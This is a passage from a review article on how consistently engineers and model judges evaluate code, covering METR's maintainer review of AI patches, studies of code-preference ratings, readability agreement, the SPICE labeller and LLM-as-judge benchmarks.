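| 0.05 | 46% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 29% | 42% |

METR has no estimate of how often maintainers mistakenly approve patches that pass the tests. The rate is unlikely to be zero, because reviewers in the controlled experiments often approved faulty code. Mistaken approvals make the models look better than they are, so correcting for them would widen the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions.

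The value of s is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 human patches. The 95 percent confidence interval around 68 percent runs from about 54 to 80 percent, so in METR's example the mergeable share could be anywhere from about 43 to 63 percent even if f is 0. METR says its results do not include this uncertainty. Its standard error of 2.7 points puts the adjusted gap between about 19 and 30 points, and including the uncertainty about the human patches widens that range to roughly 16 to 33. For the gap to disappear, the maintainers would have had to accept only about 40 percent of the human patches, well below the interval's lower bound of 54 percent.

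The 0.68 rate may also not be the right one for model-written patches. If some of the human patches are no longer mergeable, because standards have risen or because they contain a defect, then maintainers accept more than 68 percent of the patches that do meet today's standards. If 15 percent of the human patches fall short and maintainers accept none of those, s is 0.68 / 0.85, or 0.80, and the 50 percent in METR's example drops to about 43 percent. If maintainers instead recognised some of the human fixes and accepted them for that reason, the true s would be below 0.68, and METR's figures for the share of model-written patches that are mergeable would be too low.

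The two sets of patches also cover different tasks. The human patches come from a random half of the 95 tasks, but model-written patches reached the main review only if they passed the tests. Models pass more often on easy tasks, where maintainers would probably accept a larger share of human patches, in which case dividing by 0.68 overstates the models' results.

None of this changes the finding that maintainers accept far fewer model-written patches than pass the tests, but the true share of mergeable patches is much less certain.

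### Why the maintainers rejected model-written patches

METR gave the maintainers three categories for their main objection:

- Core functionality: the patch does not resolve the issue correctly, or it contains a bug.
- Breaks other code: the patch damages something unrelated.
- Code quality: the patch is wordy, ignores the project's standards or has similar faults.

All these patches had passed the hidden tests, yet The Decoder notes that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. Such errors can be checked by running the code, but METR does not report doing this, and the maintainers had no test results to consult. Some of the reported bugs may therefore not exist, though others are probably real faults that the tests were too lenient to catch.

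The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found functional faults in more of its test-passing patches. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, acceptance hardly rose, but more of the patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed the tests about as often as the best of them.

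Objections to quality are harder to verify because they often concern problems that might arise later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a C++ project where a maintainer wanted a new function to print all warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The result on screen is the same, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is enough to block the change. Another maintainer could reasonably accept it and ask for a tidier version later.

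Some quality requirements can be turned into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does this with requirements that maintainers raised during code review, and runs these tests separately from the functional tests, which check whether the code works. Across 303 tasks from 75 projects, many patches that passed the functional tests violated the review requirements. Researchers can then check whether a patch meets a requirement without asking another engineer, though whether the requirement was reasonable is still a matter of judgement.

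### Is the gap growing?

METR estimates that the models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the result is not significant at the 5 percent level, and METR treats it as weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

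The adjustment also affects this result. Before the adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which is clearly significant. Dividing the acceptance rates by 0.68 makes them appear to rise about one and a half times as fast, which brings them closer to the test scores.

A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, goes further and argues that acceptance rates did not rise at all during 2025. It tests how well different lines, fitted to four of the five acceptance rates, predict the remaining one. A flat line predicts slightly better than a rising line, with a squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129. But five rates are too few to support the post's conclusion that models had not improved at programming for more than a year. Each rate is based on about 95 tasks and has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, enough to hide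 a moderate improvement.

### METR's earlier study

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) had reported a starker result from a smaller study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the human-written tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as they stood.

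Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting faults, and one did not work correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable.

This study had no human patches for comparison, and its reviewers did not maintain the projects and knew where the patches came from. Missing tests, which METR told maintainers to ignore in the 2026 study, counted as a fault here and would alone have disqualified all four patches. The tasks were also much harder, with human fixes averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. Even without these differences, four patches would be weak evidence. If each had a 40 percent chance of acceptance, as in the 2026 study, a reviewer would reject all four about 13 percent of the time.

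### Newer models and real pull requests

METR does not claim that its 2026 results show a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. It also notes that newer models might do better, and that maintainers' standards may change as AI agents write and review more code.

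No later study seems to have repeated the blind review with newer models or given the same patch to two maintainers. The closest is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their projects and set the criteria for a mergeable solution. Software then grades the models' patches against these criteria, using tests and a language model. A patch that fails any criterion the maintainer marked as essential scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and its leaderboard now uses version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

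Lu and colleagues claim that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria, but they report no blind review to confirm it. They also don't report whether a second maintainer of the same project would have chosen the same essential criteria. The grades are more consistent than individual verdicts because every patch for a task is graded against the same list. However, that list fixes one maintainer's judgement in advance, so the benchmark cannot measure disagreement among maintainers.

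In everyday use, projects accept model-written changes much more often than METR's maintainers did. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that 71.5 percent of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents were merged, ranging from 43.0 percent for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6 percent for OpenAI's Codex. Contributors could revise these changes after feedback, and developers could choose tasks that suited the agent. The projects were probably less demanding on average than scikit-learn or pytest. Some changes may also have had little review, since half of the Codex pull requests that were merged or rejected got that decision within an hour. These merge rates therefore don't contradict METR's result. They are also no better than that result as a measure of agreement, because a merge records only the final outcome.

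## Ratings and preferences when both versions of the code work

Maintainers in METR's study rejected many working patches over code quality, but only one maintainer judged each patch, so we can't tell whether another would have raised the same objections. Other researchers have asked several people to rate the same code or choose between the same two versions. When both versions work, no test can show who is right, so these studies can measure agreement but not accuracy.

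### Three experts and two working programs

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of short Python programs for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one property: amount of commenting, modularity (division into separate functions), complexity (the time or memory needed), or readability. People wrote both programs in the complexity and readability pairs. For commenting and modularity, a small language model rewrote an existing program to add comments or functions.

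The researchers hired 73 people with a background in software engineering and a degree in computer science through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. To qualify, each had to judge eight pairs of programs correctly, for example by picking the one with more comments. Three of them then rated each pair in the study from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The scale had no neutral point, and raters could read on the screen how the two versions differed.

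One pair computes Fibonacci numbers, with few comments in version A and many in version B. The three experts gave ratings of 5, 1 and 1. The distances between them are 4, 4 and 0 points, or 2.67 on average. Mokhova and colleagues calculated this average for every pair of programs and then took the mean:

| Property | Mean distance between two experts | Pairs with experts on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
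| Commenting | 1.93 | at least 30% |
| Modularity | 1.81 | at least 24% |
| Complexity | 1.67 | at least 17% |
| Readability | 1.49 | at least 8% |
| All pairs | 1.74 | at least 20% |

The last column is calculated from the distances and does not appear in the paper. Three ratings on the same side of the scale can be at most 1.33 points apart on average, and three ratings that cross the middle can be at most 3.33 points apart. An overall mean of 1.74 is therefore possible only if, in at least a fifth of the pairs, one expert preferred A and another preferred B. The true share is almost certainly much higher, because this minimum assumes that every split was as wide as the scale allows.

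### How far the ratings are from chance

If two people picked ratings at random, with all six equally likely, they would differ by 1.94 points on average. The experts' overall distance is only about 10 percent smaller than that, and their distance for commenting is nearly the same.

Real ratings are not spread evenly, so 1.94 is only a rough baseline. Two people who picked at random but avoided both ends of the scale would differ by 1.25 points, and two who used only the ends would differ by 2.5. The smaller distance for readability may therefore mean the experts agreed more about it, or only that they used a narrower part of the scale.

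An agreement coefficient would take this into account, but Mokhova and colleagues chose not to report one. They argue that because their study is about subjective preferences, aiming for a gold standard, a single correct rating for each pair, would be a paradox. An expert who likes comments is indeed not making a mistake, but a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha doesn't require a correct rating. It would show how far the ratings depend on the programs rather than on who is rating them.

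The published distances limit how high alpha can be. On this scale, the distance expected by chance is at most 2.5, so if alpha weights disagreements by their distance, it can be at most 1 − 1.74 / 2.5, or about 0.30. If the ratings were evenly spread, alpha would be about 0.10. The experts' ratings were more balanced than those of most models, which clustered at the extremes, so the true value is probably well below 0.30.

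### Different tastes or careless ratings?

Some of the disagreement probably comes from missing context. In a separate survey of 25 software engineers, respondents said that all four properties depend on the project's requirements. The experts who rated the pairs were not given a project. They were asked which version they would choose in their daily work, and an expert who maintains old business software may want more comments than one who writes short scripts.

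The experts also considered properties other than the one that was supposed to matter. In one complexity pair, both versions find the longest sequence of characters that two texts share. One version becomes extremely slow as the texts grow, and the other stores intermediate results to avoid this. One expert gave a 2, a slight preference for the slow version, explaining that its comments were much more precise. Another gave a 3, a slight preference for the fast version, but complained that it lacked comments explaining the steps. The third gave a 5 in favor of the fast version.

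This pair also shows a weakness of measuring disagreement by the distance between ratings. The ratings of 2 and 3 are one point apart, although the experts who gave them chose different programs, while the ratings of 3 and 5 are two points apart and came from experts who chose the same program.

Participants may have disagreed more because they worked quickly. In a pilot, they rated about one pair every 40 seconds, whereas Liu and colleagues' developers spent almost eight minutes on each pair. Before asking for written reasons, Mokhova and colleagues screened for people who had answered mechanically, but they don't say whether they removed those people's ratings from the main data.

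Repeating some pairs would have helped to separate taste from carelessness, because an expert with a stable preference should give a similar rating the second time. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) checked consistency by comparing each developer's ratings of similar pieces of code. Developers were generally consistent, with notable exceptions. The researchers disagreed with each other on about 6 percent of the cases in one dataset and 15 percent in the other when they judged whether ratings were inconsistent.

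The same paper reports that language models adapted to individual developers predicted readability ratings less well than a single general model. If personal taste explained most of the disagreement, adapting the model should have helped. However, the general model also worked differently, using measurable features of the code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting to individuals.

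### Comparing a model with the experts

Mokhova and colleagues also had five language models rate the pairs. Their table lists each model's distance from the average of the three experts alongside the distance between two experts. The two numbers are not comparable, because averaging three ratings cancels out some individual variation.

Suppose experts' ratings of a pair vary around a typical value with a standard deviation of s. The difference between two experts' ratings then has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or 1.41s. The difference between one new rating and the average of three others has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/3) × s, or 1.15s. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the mean distance is also about 18 percent smaller. On average, a model that behaved exactly like another expert would differ from the three-expert average by about 1.42, even though two experts differ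 by 1.74.

The reduction depends on how the ratings are distributed. It is about 15 percent, which gives 1.47, if the ratings are spread evenly over the six points, and it disappears if the experts use only the two ends of the scale. A fair target for the models is therefore roughly 1.4 to 1.5.

| Rater | Distance from the experts' average | Difference in overall distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.25 | 0.39 |
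| Another expert (estimate) | 1.4 to 1.5 | not calculated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.49 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.89 | 0.72 |

If the comparison figure is 1.74, three models seem closer to the experts than the experts are to one another. After the adjustment, only Qwen3-Coder is clearly closer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about as far from the experts as another expert would be.

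A model's rating can be close to the experts' average without the model judging as an expert would. The average rating for the Fibonacci pair is 2.33. Qwen3-Coder and Claude both rated it 2, only 0.33 points from the average, although no expert gave it a 2. A model that gave it a 1, as two of the three experts did, would have been 1.33 points away. A fairer method would compare both the model and each expert with the average of the other two experts.

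The last column of the table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often the model and the experts used each rating. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, regardless of which programs received which rating. Randomly shuffling the experts' own ratings among the pairs would therefore give 0, even though the shuffled ratings would be unrelated to the programs. GPT-5 mini matched the experts' distribution best but was among the furthest from them on individual pairs.

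Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.447 with the experts', so the experts' ratings can't be pure noise. Part of this correlation may come from differences between the four properties. For readability alone, the correlation was 0.316 for Claude and 0.022 for Qwen3-Coder.

In another test, Mokhova and colleagues asked each model to choose between two descriptions of code, such as minimal or extensive commenting, and then between two programs that matched them. GPT-5 mini's two choices agreed in only 25 percent of cases and Claude's in 27 percent, while random choices would agree in half. When they swapped the order of the options, GPT-5 mini made the same choice in 63 percent of cases and Claude in 35 percent. The experts took neither test. Their qualification task shows that they can tell which program has more comments, but not that they choose programs with the commenting style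 they say they prefer.

Mokhova and colleagues also examined the reasons GPT-5 mini gave and found some of them brittle. In one example, the model strongly preferred bubble sort, a simple method that is slow on long lists, to merge sort, which is normally much faster. Its stated reason was that this particular merge sort was written inefficiently. Two of the three experts also preferred the bubble sort.

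### When people can run the programs

Agreement was much higher in a study where people could see what the programs did. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where a user asks for a program, such as a web page or a game, and two unnamed models each write one. The website runs both programs and displays the results at the same time, so a faster model gains no advantage. The user can try the programs and edit the code before voting for A, B, a tie or "both bad".

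The website collected about 14,000 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two rounds in which the code had been run. To check the quality of these votes, they gave 470 randomly chosen sessions to two experts with more than five years of experience in the relevant languages. The experts, who did not know how the users had voted, had to run every program and reach a verdict within ten minutes.

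| Compared votes | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original user and one expert | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Original user and the other expert | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The experts agreed with the users about as often as with each other, which is somewhat surprising because the users had written the requests and knew what they wanted. The kappa of 0.67 between the experts is at Krippendorff's lower threshold.

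All three rows imply an expected agreement of about 50 percent, which is what two equally common labels would produce, whereas four would produce 25 percent. Either people rarely chose a tie or "both bad", or Zhuo and colleagues merged or dropped those votes before calculating agreement, but they don't say which. Dropping the ties would probably have raised the agreement, because close calls are the hardest to agree on.

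Agreement was probably high partly because people ran the programs. A reader may struggle to tell from the source code which of two photo galleries will look better, but the difference is obvious on the screen. Gong and colleagues also found that agreement rose when annotators tested the code. Zhuo and colleagues compared judgments with and without the programs' output only for models. Of the 15 models, 13 matched the human votes more often when they received the output along with the code.

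The pairs were also less evenly matched than those of Mokhova and colleagues, who made sure that both programs worked. On BigCodeArena, one program might crash or ignore half of the request. Pairs with an obvious winner raise agreement. If two thirds of the sessions had one and the experts flipped a coin for the rest, they would still agree 83 percent of the time. The 83.2 percent therefore doesn't show how often engineers agree when both programs work well. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to cases in which both programs ran but handled inputs, error messages or the steps of using the program differently.

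The votes reflect what a program does when someone tries it briefly. In 72 percent of the recorded sessions with a program's interface, the user spent 30 seconds or less. Problems that appear only when someone changes the code a year later are unlikely to affect such a vote. Users could also vote separately on maintainability, but Zhuo and colleagues report the experts' agreement only for the overall preference.

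### Ratings of readability and maintainability

Code is maintainable if developers can easily understand and change it later. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), a review of earlier research, notes that researchers usually measure this with software that scans for warning signs, such as excessive complexity. When they ask people, they often ask about readability instead. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025), 45 students imagined they were maintainers and chose the more readable of two versions, one with a maintainability problem and one in which a model had fixed it.

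In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs*, Chand, Kilic and colleagues (2025) had nine working developers, each with four to eight years of experience, rate the same 20 programs. These were the original solutions to five problems and three models' refactorings of each solution. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and here the models moved parts of long functions into new, separately named ones. The developers rated their agreement with statements such as "I can easily understand what this code does" from −2 (totally disagree) to +2 (totally agree). Two other statements covered maintainability: whether the developer would feel comfortable adding features, and whether they could easily find and fix errors.

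Refactorings by Qwen2.5-Coder received the highest ratings, averaging 1.18 for readability and more than 1.1 for both maintainability statements. The original programs averaged below zero on all three. The standard deviation of Qwen2.5-Coder's readability ratings was 0.50, and Chand and colleagues took its relatively small spreads as a sign of strong agreement. But their weighted kappa, which gives less weight to small differences than to large ones, averaged only about 0.30 across all pairs of developers and ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 depending on the statement.

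Ratings can have a small spread without any agreement about which programs are better. Suppose two developers rate four refactorings:

| | Refactoring 1 | Refactoring 2 | Refactoring 3 | Refactoring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Developer B | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

In this example, both developers like all four refactorings, and the standard deviation is 0.5. But each gives the higher rating to exactly the ones the other rates lower, so weighted kappa is −1, the lowest possible value. The real data show a milder version of this pattern. On readability, Qwen2.5-Coder had the smallest standard deviation of the three models but also the lowest kappa, 0.24. CodeQwen1.5 had a standard deviation of 0.60 and a kappa of 0.34.

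A low kappa is partly expected when nearly all the ratings are positive, for the same reason that kappa drops when few benchmark tasks are broken. The developers broadly agreed that Qwen2.5-Coder's refactorings were good, which is useful to a company choosing a model. They agreed much less about the individual programs, which is what matters to a team deciding whether to accept a particular change.

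Chand and colleagues considered the ratings consistent enough to support their conclusions, which is reasonable for averages. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability grows with the number of raters. It gives the average of nine people whose pairwise agreement is 0.30 a reliability of 9 × 0.30 / (1 + 8 × 0.30), or about 0.79. A single developer's rating is still a poor predictor of another developer's. The averages also cover only five problems, taken from a collection of programming-competition solutions with a median length of about 30 lines.

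The maintainability ratings are untested predictions, because nobody in the study had to add a feature or fix an error. Automatic measures cannot readily replace these ratings. DeepSeek-Coder's refactorings had shorter and less complex functions than CodeQwen1.5's, but developers were less willing to accept them, with an average rating of 0.29 compared with 0.49.

### Do colleagues agree more than strangers?

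*Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports much higher agreement among Java developers who had all contributed regularly to one codebase. Agreement was 0.78 for readability and for whether the code was concise, but only 0.53 for whether it used familiar patterns. The paper suggests that the developers' shared background explains the high agreement, which may exist only within a company or a group with similar habits. If so, strangers hired through a website should agree less than members of one team, even when equally skilled.

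The 0.78 may be closer to Chand and colleagues' 0.30 than it looks. The paper reporting 0.78 interprets its values using guidelines for intraclass correlations, which can describe either a single rater or the average of a panel. The calculation for nine developers shows that the coefficient for a panel's average can reach 0.79 even if its members agree only weakly.

The same paper cites earlier studies in which individual ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average readability score. This figure also overstates how closely individual raters agree with each other. If the panel is large, two raters who each correlate at 0.5 with its average will correlate with each other at only about 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5).

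### Different ideas of quality

Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. In *Developers talking about code quality* (2023), Börstler, Bennin and colleagues conclude that some of the properties developers consider most important lack clear definitions and are hard to measure. They interviewed 34 professional developers, programming teachers and students, who brought their own examples of good and bad code. When the interviewees explained what makes code easy to understand, they most often named documentation, structure and readability.

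The interviews show that developers share a vocabulary, but because everyone brought different code, they don't show whether two developers would have judged the same program differently. Even with a shared vocabulary, two people who both value good documentation can disagree about the Fibonacci program, because one finds a comment on every step helpful and the other finds it distracting.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *How Developers and Managers Define and Trade Productivity for Quality* (2021), developers and managers both most often defined quality as robustness, which covers reliability, performance, testing and security. That survey asked about quality in people's work as a whole, whereas Börstler and colleagues asked about source code. An engineer asked only which of two programs is "better" could reasonably answer either question.

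Even readability alone has no agreed set of parts. For *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), researchers interviewed Java developers about what makes AI-generated code readable and collected 123 pairs of opposite descriptions. Three experts then sorted the pairs, one into 15 groups, one into 11 and one into 8. The experts may only have preferred broader or narrower categories, but engineers using a rating form based on one expert's groups would have rated different things from engineers using a form based on another's.

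Raters agree much more when they look for specific faults defined in advance. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), two of the authors independently examined pairs of model-written and human-written programs, using a list of nine common readability problems. Their average kappa was 0.79 for the problems and 0.84 for four broader aspects of readability. Engineers who hadn't worked on the study might not apply the list as consistently. Two engineers who find the same faults can also disagree about how much those faults matter and prefer different programs.

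## Model judges measured against engineers' agreement with one another

Having several engineers label every task is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. They usually test this model judge by counting how often its labels match the engineers' labels. The result also depends on how much the engineers agree with one another, because when two engineers label a task differently, the model cannot match both.

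### How wrong labels limit a judge's score

Suppose engineers label 100 tasks as fair or unfair, and 15 of their labels are wrong at random. A judge that is right about every task will score only 85 percent against those labels, because its 15 apparent errors are the engineers' mistakes.

The same noise also makes judges look more alike than they are. If a judge is right with probability a, the labels are wrong with probability e, and the two make their mistakes independently, then:

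score = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The second term covers tasks on which the judge and the label are both wrong and therefore match. When e is 0.15, a judge that is right 90 percent of the time scores 78 percent and one that is right 80 percent of the time scores 71 percent, so a real difference of ten points appears as seven.

The formula does not hold if the judge and the engineers make the same mistakes. A judge that repeated all 15 errors would score 100 percent, although it was right about only 85 tasks. Such errors are common in this field. In OpenAI's 2024 data, two researchers later rejected 148 of the 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted. If the researchers were right, a judge that spotted those faults would be marked wrong on all 148 tasks.

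A useful comparison is therefore how well another engineer would have scored against the same labels.

### The SPICE labeller

Oliva and colleagues tried to replicate OpenAI's labelling by hand and got low alphas. They then built SPICE to label automatically, with separate procedures for the issue text and the tests.

To label the issue text, SPICE strips the formatting and gives a language model only the title and description. OpenAI's annotators had also seen the original fix. The model's instructions include a checklist of things to look for, such as vague language or missing steps to reproduce a bug. The checklist comes from the reasons the annotators wrote for 20 issues on which all three had agreed. The model returns a label and an explanation.

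To judge the tests, the model also needs the code. SPICE uses Aider, an open-source programming assistant, to summarise the project's main classes and functions, and gives the model this summary along with the files that the gold patch and the tests change. The model then scores the tests from 0 to 3. If the score is above 0, it must describe a valid solution that the tests would miss. SPICE does not run any code, whereas the agents that OpenAI later used to audit SWE-Bench Pro could run the tests.

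SPICE runs each procedure three times and takes the majority label, or the middle one if all three differ. This costs about $5 per 1,000 tasks, compared with an estimated $100,000 for human labelling.

Oliva and colleagues tested SPICE on 110 of OpenAI's labelled tasks, usually ten per project, with the annotators' majority vote as the reference. It matched the majority on 87.3 percent of the issue texts and 68.5 percent of the tests. The beta-binomial model of the 2024 labels gives two comparison figures, which do not appear in *SPICE*:

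| Match with the majority of three annotators | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A program that accepts every task (estimate) | 86% | 62% |
| A fourth annotator (estimate) | 80% | 75% |
| SPICE | 87.3% | 68.5% |

SPICE's score for the issue text is higher than a fourth engineer would be expected to get, but a program that never objected to anything would do almost as well, because few texts had a majority of engineers against them. For the tests, SPICE's score falls between the two comparison figures, and both are within its margin of error of about 9 points. The estimates describe all 1,699 tasks, and SPICE's sample may contain a different mix of tasks.

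The introduction to *SPICE* also reports 67 percent accuracy in identifying the tasks labelled "unsolvable", but the paper never shows how this was calculated. If it means that SPICE caught 67 percent of the tasks that OpenAI's any-flag rule removed, the result could be respectable. By the beta-binomial model, a fourth annotator would object to the tests in only about 56 percent of the tasks where at least one of the first three had done so. But the figure is hard to judge without the rate of false alarms. A program that rejected every task would catch all of the removed ones and agree with OpenAI's decision on 68 percent of tasks overall.

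Oliva and colleagues call their two match rates lower bounds on SPICE's accuracy, arguing that labels on which it agrees with the annotators are probably correct. That doesn't follow. SPICE may have been right on some of the tasks where it contradicted the annotators, but its accuracy would still be below the match rates if it shared their mistakes on a larger number of tasks.

Two members of the annotation team also read SPICE's label and explanation for each of 48 tasks and said whether they agreed, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers judged 93.5 percent of the issue-text labels correct, but only 60 percent of the test labels. They noticed that SPICE often rejected simple but valid tests. Because they had read SPICE's explanations before deciding, they may have accepted some labels that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

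SPICE also rejected the tests in 52 of 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all of which three annotators had accepted. Of 25 leading systems, 32 percent solved the median rejected task, compared with 44 percent for the median task among the rest of the tasks. Some of the rejections may be correct, but the rejected tasks may also just be harder.

### Repeatable labels can still be wrong

Three runs of one model are not three independent judgments, so consistent answers don't show that its labels are more reliable than those of engineers who disagree with one another. A model that wrongly marks short tests as inadequate will probably do so in all three runs, and the majority vote will preserve the mistake.

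Disagreement between runs is more informative. When the reviewers rejected SPICE's label for the tests, the alpha between its three runs was −0.059, no better than chance. When they accepted the label, alpha was 0.45. Oliva and colleagues suggest using agreement between runs as a measure of confidence. This makes sense for deciding which labels a person should check first, but it will not reveal labels the model consistently gets wrong.

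Similar explanations don't show that a label is valid. Oliva and colleagues measured how closely SPICE's explanations resembled the annotators' and found a median similarity of 0.74 for the tests, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The measure compares the general meaning of two texts, so two explanations may score as similar because they mention the same function and error message, even if one calls the test too narrow and the other calls it acceptable.

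The labeller's strictness matters when nobody checks its output. Oliva and colleagues used SPICE to label 6,802 SWE-Gym tasks, and it marked 41.5 percent of the issues as underspecified and 50.9 percent of the tests as inadequate. For OpenAI's tasks, a majority vote among annotators would have put those figures at about 14 and 38 percent. SWE-Gym's tasks may be worse, or SPICE may be stricter than engineers. The team's own labels for SWE-Gym agreed too little to settle the question.

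### Predicting which code a developer will choose

Preferences raise a different problem, because there is no correct label for the judge to find. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, asked 13 model judges to predict which of two pieces of code a developer had chosen while working. They used about 500 pairs in each of three settings:

- Completions: an editor suggested two ways to fill a gap in a file.
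- Edits: the developer selected some code and described a change, and two models each made it.
- Chat: two models answered a programming request.

Human annotators also reviewed 30 pairs from each of the three settings. The majority's choice matched the developer's in 25, 20 and 21 pairs.

| | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 66–93% | 49–81% | 52–83% |
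| Best judge on all pairs | 60.8% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Best judge on pairs where order made no difference | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |

For edits, the confidence interval includes 50 percent, so the annotators could have been guessing. The developers knew their projects and what they planned to do next, and may have chosen an edit for reasons nobody else could see. If so, a judge's low score for edits reflects that missing information as much as the judge's ability.

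The two rows for the judges differ because the order of the answers affected many verdicts. Mittal and colleagues showed the judges each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. GPT-5's scores imply that it chose the same answer both times in about 83 percent of the chat pairs. Atla Selene 1 Mini, a small model trained specifically for judging, did so in only about 30 percent.

In the scores on all pairs, a verdict that changed with the order of the answers appears to count as wrong. A judge that guessed at random would then score 25 percent, because it would have to match the developer's choice in both orders. Many judges could therefore score below 50 percent without doing worse than chance. Reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, are unaffected by order, so their chance level is still 50 percent. Two of the three best scores on all pairs belong to reward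 models.

The annotators' lead over the best judge depends on which pairs are counted. On all pairs, it is 22.5, 19.7 and 12.4 percentage points. But the annotators' score carries no penalty for inconsistency, and Mittal and colleagues do not report showing them the pairs twice. Counting only the pairs on which a judge was consistent shrinks the lead to 15.2, 10.5 and 2.6 points. This comparison favours the judges, because it drops the pairs they found hardest to decide. The chat sample, with 30 examples, is far too small to establish a 2.6-point lead.

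The annotators' figure is also for a majority judgment, which should vary less than a single engineer's. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the newest models judge.

### What judges and developers look for

Mittal and colleagues then tried to find out why the judges chose differently from the developers. A model and three engineers each described differences between pairs of answers, and another model merged the descriptions into a list of criteria. GPT-5.1 then recorded which answer in each pair better met each criterion. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, to estimate how much weight the developers and each judge gave to each criterion. The judges as a group gave eight criteria significantly different weights than the developers did.

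For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code did what was required, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem.

One pair of completions computes, for each day in a list of stock prices, how many days in a row the price had been no higher than it was that day. The first version handles every day in the same loop. The second sets the first day's answer separately and starts the loop on the second day. Five of the eight judges that gave a consistent verdict preferred the first version, but the developer chose the second. Both choices are easy to defend, so one developer's decision doesn't show that the five judges were wrong.

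The weights depend on a model's labels. When Mittal and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score the criteria again, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.905. This shows that the scoring was repeatable, but not that engineers would have agreed on, for example, which of two answers was clearer.

### Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other

Some researchers measure a judge against each engineer individually and compare the result with the agreement between engineers. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, did this with SWE-Judge, which combines several ways of asking OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether a piece of code, a patch or a description of code is correct. The model can:

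- score it directly;
- score it, then recheck its own reasons;
- compare it with a correct solution;
- write tests and work out, without running them, whether the code would pass;
- list what makes the correct solution work and look for the same features.

The first method has two versions, with and without the correct solution. Counting both, there are six methods, which can form 57 teams of two or more. For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues chose the team whose average score best matched people's ratings on ten examples.

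| What people rated | Average kappa between two people | Average kappa between a person and SWE-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python answers to programming questions | 0.257 | 0.241 |
| Python code for cards in a computer game | 0.305 | 0.351 |
| Patches from automatic repair tools | 0.601 | 0.667 |
| Written summaries of Java code | 0.155 | 0.046 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that SWE-Judge could reliably replace people for the first three tasks. The claim has some support for the patches, which come from Le and colleagues' study, because the developers agreed fairly well. For the two code-writing tasks, the result means only that SWE-Judge disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's standard rates a kappa of 0.24 as poor for both human and model raters.

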